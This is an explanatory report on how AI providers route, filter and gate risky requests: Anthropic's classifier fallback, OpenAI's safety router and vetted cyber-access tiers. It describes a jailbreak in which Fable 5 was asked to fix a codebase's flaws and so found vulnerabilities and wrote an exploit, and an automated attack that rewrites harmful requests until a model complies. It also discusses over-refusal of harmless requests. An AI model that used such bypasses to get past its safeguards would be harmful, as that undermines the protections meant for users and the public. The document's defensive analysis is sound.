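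According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials had orally described a possible jailbreak to the company. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past the safeguards. In response to these prompts, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

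The German broadcaster DW called the order an escalation in a dispute that followed failed negotiations over military and intelligence use of Anthropic's technology. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Neither report establishes that the dispute caused the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI companies should consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

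Anthropic again relied on the capability argument in its defence. When it gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit, down to its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already buy. However, Anthropic ran the comparisons itself while it badly wanted the order lifted. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't report any such check of the model comparisons.

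To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so a person who tries the technique now gets a notice and then much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On the capability argument alone, these extra false positives brought no benefit.

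Anthropic justified the change with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. An attacker who fools the classifier a little can get only requests in the margin past it, and has to fool it much more to get dangerous ones through. Blocking the Amazon technique restored part of the margin. A wide margin is more practical with a fallback model than with a filter, which would refuse every harmless request inside it.

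The capability argument also appears in Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

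The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Narrower classifiers since July

On 6 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its apps and on its own developer platform, with outside cloud services to follow. It had rewritten the list of permitted and forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The announcement, published the next day, reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the updated classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is a different measure, and it does not cover researchers' requests. Requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

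Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a larger change in cybersecurity. Anthropic now allows the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. By Anthropic's account, that ability had been grounds for a shutdown less than three months before it became a supported feature. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, but part of that reduction comes from the new permission rather than better detection.

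### What a developer receives

Fallback is on by default in the Claude apps, but developers using the API have to request it. Suppose a security company uses Fable 5.1 through the API to write an exploit for a flaw in its own product, and a classifier flags the request. Without fallback, the company's software receives a successful response (HTTP status 200) with the stop reason "refusal" and a `stop_details` object containing a category and a written explanation. Software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately.

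As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal. Both fields can be empty when a refusal fits none of them.

| Category | What the request could do or asks for | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploits | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
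| `reasoning_extraction` | Reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Break the usage policy in some other area | No |

When the company sets the `fallbacks` parameter to "default", Anthropic chooses the fallback model by category. In this example, Opus 4.8 would get the request. Anthropic doesn't publish the routing for each model, so the company learns from the response which model answered. A company that wants to use only models it has tested with its product can instead list up to three, which the API tries in order. Anthropic permits only certain fallbacks for each model.

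A fallback starts only when a classifier refuses a request. If Fable 5.1 is overloaded, the company gets the usual error. If the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is overloaded, the company gets the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly. The router then acts as a filter, so Anthropic tells developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model.

The classifier may also trigger after Fable 5.1 has written part of the answer. If the answer is streaming to the user, Anthropic inserts a marker at that point, and Opus 4.8 continues from the text so far. If the company asked for the complete answer at once, Anthropic discards the unfinished text, and Opus 4.8 starts again without seeing it.

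The streaming version slightly weakens the capability argument. That argument depends on the weaker model working alone, but here it continues a response that the stronger model began. If the difficult part of a task is choosing the approach, an attacker may already have what they need by the time the classifier reacts. How much this matters depends on how quickly the classifier stops dangerous text. Starting the response again avoids the problem but means a longer wait.

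Every response names the model that produced it. When one model refuses and another takes over, a marker identifies both and gives the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list shows each attempt with its token counts. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 reads 535 tokens and produces none, and then Opus 4.8 reads 412 and writes 264.

After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they also have fallback switched on. Otherwise, Fable 5.1 would probably refuse each new turn because the flagged message is still part of the conversation, and the company making the requests would wait and sometimes pay for every attempt. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the conversation's opening and the name of the model that answered. It does not store the text for this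 purpose.

Harmless follow-up questions therefore get the weaker model too. This resembles OpenAI's rerouting of whole accounts, but it affects only one conversation and expires. Answers in this period carry no marker, because no model refused on that turn, so the developer has to check the model's name or the list of attempts. An application that runs several agents needs to switch on fallback for each one. The launch guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), explains that only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the other model, so a finished piece of work can combine output from both models.

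According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, app users see a notice and a label on the answer when a flagged request is sent to Opus, and the conversation stays on Opus until they switch back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

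### Who pays for the switch

At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for such refusals in the three categories marked in the table, to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards. It chose those categories because its measured false positive rates for them were low as of September 2026. A chemist flagged by mistake may still pay twice, once for Fable 5.1's refusal and once for the less capable model's answer. In every category, users still pay for an answer that a classifier stops partway.

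Switching models during a long conversation adds a less obvious cost. Anthropic caches the processed form of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history at every turn, but one model can't use another's cache. At launch, according to Bricken and colleagues, writing to a cache cost 1.25 or 2 times the normal price of input, depending on how long the cache lasted, and reading from it cost a tenth of the normal price. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, switching models would therefore cost as much as at least 125,000 ordinary input tokens, while staying on the same model would cost as much as 10,000.

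Anthropic refunds the difference, so a false positive doesn't carry this extra charge. The refund is automatic when Anthropic handles the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry receive a credit token with the refusal and have to return it within five minutes, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that also has classifiers, offers neither the refund nor automatic fallback through the API.

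### Requests with no fallback

For `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic recommends no other model, so the refusal stands even when the developer has chosen the default routing. Many of these requests are innocent; for example, a developer may have asked the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer or to keep a running log of its thoughts. Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt to ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

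The capability argument doesn't support using a fallback model for distillation attempts. Anthropic is protecting the model's reasoning, which competitors could use as training material, and a fallback model's reasoning is also worth copying. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* confirms that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block such requests outright. Anthropic's documents are slightly inconsistent about Fable. At launch, distillation attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, and the help article for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists them among the requests that are meant to fall back.

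The `frontier_llm` category has a fallback, but the category exists partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic describes it as work on competing AI models, which its terms restrict, so the company has concerns beyond whether a weaker model can answer safely.

### Why biology and hacking go to different models

When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 was its only fallback model. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's help pages in October gave these destinations:

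| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Opus 5 can receive biology requests because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. It is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic gives it similar biology safeguards. Opus 5 also has its own cybersecurity classifiers and passes requests for exploits or penetration testing to Opus 4.8. Sending Fable 5's flagged hacking requests to Opus 5 would be pointless if Opus 5 then had to pass them to Opus 4.8.

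The pattern fits a rule of using, for each subject, the most capable model that is still below the level of concern, although Anthropic doesn't state it this way. The rule gives honest users the best answer that the capability argument allows. It also requires a provider to measure danger separately for each subject, since a model can be safe enough for one kind of request but not another.

The list keeps changing as models improve. Opus 5.5, released in September, was strong enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls back to Sonnet 5. Each new model capable enough to need such classifiers also needs an older, less capable fallback, so the provider has to keep old models running. If OpenAI had kept the Codex arrangement from February, it would have needed another model to route requests to once it withdrew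 GPT-5.2.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 give a rough idea of how much a fallback lowers quality. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. When the safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks. The difference of about five points would probably have been larger if Fable 5.1 had refused those tasks. It may also be partly due to chance, since Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test and the standard error on a related one was around four points.

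Averages like this don't show who bears the loss. Someone who asks what a cell is and gets Opus 5 by mistake probably can't tell the difference. But a drug designer wants the skill that Anthropic is withholding, and Anthropic chose Opus 5 because it has less of that skill. Making the fallback less useful to attackers also makes it less useful to professionals who ask the same questions. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

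## The case for answering with more care

Routing a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in the information an answer would contain, but it is a poor choice for somebody who writes to ChatGPT late at night that they can't see a reason to go on. Their message may not ask for anything dangerous, so withholding information protects nobody. An error message could make things worse, because the person has reached out and received no help. They need a better answer than the model they happened to pick would give, whether from another model, the same model under different instructions, or a person.

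A careful answer can still contain a refusal. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and ChatGPT then steers towards safer responses and displays local crisis services. OpenAI calls this general approach "safe completion", in which the model declines the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest as far as it safely can. A filter can also decline and include a helpline number in its fixed message, but it can't respond to anything else the person wrote.

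### ChatGPT's safety router in autumn 2025

OpenAI announced its plan to reroute requests from people in distress on 2 September 2025, after several deaths. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* describes two of the cases. The parents of a 16-year-old in California had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts before he killed himself. In the other case, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT appeared to support his paranoid delusions. Until then, OpenAI had mostly responded to suicidal messages with hotline information.

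A month after launching a router with GPT-5, OpenAI planned to have it also send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI gave two reasons. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI had also trained them with "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, and in its tests they followed those rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

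The Decoder said it was unclear whether the switch would help, but cited some evidence that it might. On Spiral-Bench, which tests whether chatbots encourage a user's delusions, reasoning models were far less likely to reinforce dangerous beliefs. They more often pushed back, calmed the situation or recommended professional help.

In late September, users found that ChatGPT was already switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The router ran on each message separately and switched models only temporarily, so a different model could answer a single message in a long chat. ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked, which started a separate dispute about disclosure.

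Some users tried to work out where their messages were going. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex used telemetry, the technical data the app exchanges with OpenAI, to identify a destination labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Citing this analysis, The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went there, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. A second destination, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to receive prompts that might be asking for something illegal. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* also reported that ChatGPT switched models on emotional and legal topics.

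On 3 October, OpenAI switched to sending flagged messages to GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, calm a conversation down and point people to crisis services. OpenAI judged that the model now handled these questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking and could help users sooner.

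In September, OpenAI argued that a careful answer needed a slow model. By October, it had trained much the same care into a fast model that most people were already using. From then on, the router mainly helped people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o, many of them because they liked how it talked.

### What the 65 to 80% figure measures

On 27 October OpenAI claimed that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. It published the evidence in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A response counted as unsatisfactory if it did not fully match guides that OpenAI had written and checked with outside mental health experts. The range comes from estimates on real traffic, and OpenAI also reported results from clinicians and automated graders.

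| Area | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory responses, real traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Satisfactory responses, judged by AI (August model → October model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

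The automated results look the most impressive but deserve the most caution. Language models graded more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to score low. A later model can therefore show a much larger improvement on these tests than it would in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

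Psychiatrists and psychologists found a smaller improvement, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5. Any two of these experts reached the same verdict on a response only 71 to 77% of the time, and this disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure whether a model is "more careful".

The addendum compares two versions of one model and does not test the routing. It does not report how often the router picked the right messages or how people reacted when the model changed mid-conversation. The estimate for self-harm in real traffic may partly reflect rerouting, because OpenAI credits it to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of rerouting.

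The clinicians' comparison is the closest thing to evidence for the router. The router sent some GPT-4o users' messages to the updated GPT-5, which the clinicians judged to give 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. A correctly flagged message therefore probably got a better answer after the switch. But all these tests graded only the text of the answers, so they don't show what happened to the people who read them.

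### The move from router to default model

OpenAI relied on the same reasoning when it cut back its router in December 2025. Free and Go users lost automatic switching, and The Decoder reported that they also lost the routing of messages that showed psychological distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. If the default model is as careful as the specialist one, a router adds only the risk of a mistaken switch.

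That condition has to hold for every new default model, and OpenAI's published scores have not risen steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses to difficult self-harm prompts that contained no forbidden content: 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87.8% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable, and OpenAI cautions that such scores vary somewhat between runs. Still, GPT-5.2 Instant, the model OpenAI cited when it withdrew the distress routing, did better on this test than its next two successors.

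OpenAI runs these tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so a good score can't depend on a router. It has also started using simulated users who react to each answer, because some problems appear only in long exchanges. On those tests, GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two further changes. The company trained ChatGPT to reinterpret a request in light of earlier messages, since a question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after signs of distress. It also introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later chat, but only for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

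OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. When the warning signs were spread across separate chats, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the rates behind these percentages, so they don't show how many bad answers remain. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT respond warily to somebody who has given no reason for concern, and that person would have trouble guessing why.

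ChatGPT can still switch models for safety on the Plus and Pro plans. But in February 2026 OpenAI removed both GPT-4o, the model whose users complained most, and GPT-5 Instant, the model it chose in October 2025 to receive rerouted requests. In October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 Sol the standard chat model on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-6 Luna the standard on the free and Go plans. Most of the extra care now has to come from the model the person is already using.

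### PrimeGuard: one model under different instructions

OpenAI's figures don't show whether sorting requests helps in itself. Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *PrimeGuard* by routing requests between two copies of the same model with different instructions. They started from a trade-off they call the "guardrail tax", in which telling a model what to avoid tends to make it less helpful with harmless requests.

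The operator first writes directives for what the model should do, such as being a helpful assistant, and restrictions on what it should not do. The restrictions in the experiment covered 15 subjects, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. One copy of the model, the guard, receives both the directives and the restrictions, while the other, the main model, receives only the directives.

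When a query arrives, the guard puts it in one of three categories, explains the choice briefly and writes a tip on how to respond. What happens next depends on the category:

- **No violation:** the main model answers, with a tip that encourages it to be helpful.
- **Direct violation:** the main model also answers, but the tip tells it to decline politely.
- **Potential violation:** the guard reconsiders the query and its own first analysis, and then writes the answer itself.

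Suppose someone asks how con artists win an elderly person's trust. The guard might flag the question as a potential violation of the fraud rule. After reconsidering, it could explain the warning signs to a worried relative without including a script for the con. The main model never applies the fraud rule, so the rule can't make it overly cautious about unrelated questions.

Manczak and colleagues compared PrimeGuard with simpler guardrails that treat every query alike. One puts the restrictions in the system message, another adds the same short safety reminder to each query, and a third makes the model analyse the user's intention before it answers. The table shows the results for Mixtral-8x22B, the largest model they tested. AI judges graded the answers, and they agreed well with human raters on safety and refusals.

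| Method | Safe responses to about 1,740 unsafe prompts | Helpfulness on 200 ordinary prompts (1 to 5) | Refusals of safe prompts that look unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added guardrail | 60.8% | 4.170 | 0.8% |
| Restrictions in the system message | 77.2% | 4.140 | 0.8% |
| Fixed reminder | 84.7% | 4.085 | 1.6% |
| Intention analysis | 97.1% | 4.045 | 0.0% |
| PrimeGuard | 97.0% | 4.285 | 0.0% |

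PrimeGuard was as safe as intention analysis and about a quarter of a point more helpful. It did much better against an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. Out of 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on all of them against the unguarded model, 68% against intention analysis and 8% against PrimeGuard. The column on refusals is less informative because a single prompt changes the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

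The advantage shrank on smaller models, which are worse at following the guard's instructions. With Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against PrimeGuard and 40% against intention analysis. PrimeGuard also raised that model's refusal rate on the safe prompts from zero to 10.4%. In 1 to 5% of cases, the software could not choose a route because the guard's output was in the wrong format, so an operator would also have to decide how to handle those queries.

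In another experiment on Mistral-7B, Manczak and colleagues treated every query as a potential violation. Unsafe responses fell from 48 to 32 and mistaken refusals from 13 to 5, but helpfulness also fell, from 4.01 to 3.5. Sorting is worthwhile because it limits the loss of helpfulness to the requests that need care.

The comparison didn't include a filter that blocks requests, so the results don't show that routing beats blocking. They also come from 2024 models. Even then, Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained more strictly, gave safe responses to 97.6% of the unsafe prompts with no guardrail at all. A provider with a model like that has less to gain from PrimeGuard, at least on prompts that nobody has tuned to get past the model's training.

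### Handing over to people

A person can help someone in distress in ways no model can, such as by visiting them. The simplest handover is a referral, in which ChatGPT gives the user the number of a crisis helpline. This costs the provider little and works at any scale, but it depends on the user making the call while in distress.

OpenAI has added a handover that doesn't depend on this. Its Trusted Contact feature, which began rolling out in May 2026, lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then finds that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact, encourages the user to contact that person directly, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

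A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message leaves out the chat to protect the user's privacy.

The feature extends an arrangement for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents who have linked their account to their child's may get an alert after the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI says it shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

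It makes sense for a person to check the detector's result before an alert goes out to a user's contact. A false alarm that sends a message to another model only gives the user a slightly odd answer, while one that tells a user's mother that her son may be suicidal does much more harm. But an hour is a long time in an emergency, and the reviewers don't take over the chat. Until the contact responds, the user has only the model's answer and the helpline number, so both still have to be good.

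The number of users also limits how much people can do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations. A small team can't review them all and doesn't try to, because the alerts for adults cover only those who have signed up. People with nobody to nominate, some of whom may need the alerts most, get no benefit from them.

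### Objections from the people it rerouted

Many users found the router of autumn 2025 condescending. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. Lex noted that less than two weeks before users discovered the router, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to "treat our adult users like adults". An adult who wants to discuss a bereavement with a particular model has not asked for protection and may resent it.

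OpenAI replied in part that the intervention was small. Turley stressed that the switch was temporary and compared it to the existing practice of sending hard questions to a reasoning model. The comparison is weak because a user who gets extra reasoning still gets their question answered, while the safety router changed the manner of the answer, which was often what the user cared about. OpenAI also gave itself 120 days to improve the system. Trusted Contact is less open to the charge of paternalism than the router, since adults choose whether to join and can leave at any time.

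Other users objected to losing continuity. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber complained of being unable to keep a chat on GPT-4o, and said the replacement seemed more limited and disrupted ongoing projects. Switching models message by message adds to this problem because the tone can change twice within a few lines. Anthropic's fallback avoids that by keeping the conversation on the second model after a switch.

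People attached to GPT-4o disagreed with OpenAI about more than tone. OpenAI considers exclusive attachment to a model, at the expense of relationships with people, harmful in itself, and it trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with others. These users sometimes wanted to preserve the attachment that OpenAI wanted to weaken, and better detection can't settle that disagreement. A sudden change of voice could also upset a user who relies on one model for comfort, and OpenAI's tests of single answers would miss this.

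The best-supported complaint is that the detector flagged messages that were emotional but not dangerous. OpenAI had said it would reroute messages showing acute distress, but Lex found that the system also rerouted harmless personal messages. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

Some false alarms are unavoidable when the detector is looking for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 50 in every 100,000. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would flag 45 of the 50 messages along with about 1,000 others, so about 96% of the messages it rerouted would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements, comparing them to tests for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives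 in order to find enough real cases.

These odds favour a careful answer over a refusal, because most people flagged would lose little from a gentler reply and quite a lot from an error message. They also explain why so many people complained, since the switch would have been a mistake for nearly everyone who noticed it.

OpenAI has since worked on improving ChatGPT's judgement rather than defending the false alarms. It says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fear, anger and fiction from real threats. When it tested the safety summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and an average over everyday chats reveals little about the grieving or angry users who complained in 2025.

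## The case for deciding by who asks, or inside the model

Filters and routers both depend on a detector that reads the request, but the text of a dual-use request may not show whether a security tester or an intruder wrote it. A provider can check who the user is and why they need the model, or train the model to write only what would be acceptable for anyone to have. Supporters of either approach still want some screening of individual requests, but they wouldn't rely on it for the main decision.

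### Checking the person

Vetting reduces the share of criminals among the people who get access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want a working exploit and 100 of them are criminals. If a vetting process approves 80% of the honest applicants and 2% of the criminals, the approved group contains 7,920 honest users and two criminals. But the process also turns away 1,980 honest people.

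OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on this reasoning in February 2026, with identity checks for risky security work and an invitation-only programme for more permissive models. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a user's access level can change the answer to one prompt. The prompt asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a common web technology. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a warning that the chat was flagged, or a refusal that offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. A vetted user gets a vulnerable test server and an exploit that breaks into it, but GPT-5.5 declines when that user asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, builds the tool for attacking live sites and tries it on a local copy.

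In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

Anthropic began with tighter restrictions. In June it gave Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, only to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in its Project Glasswing. Other security professionals could apply to the free Cyber Verification Program, but according to Anthropic it covered only Opus and Sonnet models at that time. Since October, the *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. An independent researcher can now apply for a class of model that only selected organisations could use in April.

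| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
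| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of security work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review together with the US government |

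Approval relaxes only some safeguards. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about virology gets the same treatment as anyone else. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones.

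OpenAI narrows its approval differently, by limiting it to a particular user or project, using a particular model and product. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them, and in the Codex app the user must also turn them on for each request.

### Objections to vetting

The people vetting excludes often have no employer to vouch for them. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers. A small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof can enter Red Team Access only if it registered as a business at least a year ago, employs two testers with offensive security certificates and can show recent work. A talented new firm would fail the first condition.

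Even an approved individual may gain little on the newest models. OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6 Astra for Daybreak Blue users, so a researcher who has passed every check gets the same answers from Astra as an unvetted user. GPT-6 Sol and some other models do refuse Blue users less. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

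O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on cannot afford them. This overstates the barrier to Anthropic's lowest tier, which accepts open-source maintainers on ordinary paid plans and aims to decide on applications within two days. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. It is harder to answer O'Shei's other point, that a head start for selected defenders ends when equally capable models become widely available, leaving any unfixed software exposed.

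Applicants also give up privacy. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. By default, Anthropic retains participants' data so that people can review what its automated monitoring flags. Penetration testers' conversations can describe unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's systems, so a leak could do a lot of damage. Anthropic exempts some organisations, and it plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

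An identity check establishes who opened an account, but a thief may use the account later. Both companies have therefore added security requirements. OpenAI disables password sign-in and email recovery for individuals in Daybreak and accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. Anthropic makes organisations replace API keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

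These measures don't stop an approved person from misusing their own access. A job title also doesn't show whether someone has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but the confirmation is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic can't check each one.

The provider also decides who counts as trustworthy. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours people who are already well known. Anthropic's criteria are easier to check. For example, a testing firm can qualify by being a full member of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. However, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. For Specialized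 Access, a European company that wants to test its own country's power grid needs approval from an American company that reviews the application with the US government. That is a lot to accept after the June 2026 order, in which the same government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models.

### Giving people the result without the model

Anthropic has found a way to help more defenders without vetting each of them for direct access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it towards harm. The risk is much lower if the user can receive only a patch or a security alert.

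Claude Security, a code-scanning product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, works this way. The customer picks a repository, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer gets a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer has no place to type a request for an exploit. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies. OpenAI says access to the models stays with the approved partner and doesn't pass to the partner's customers.

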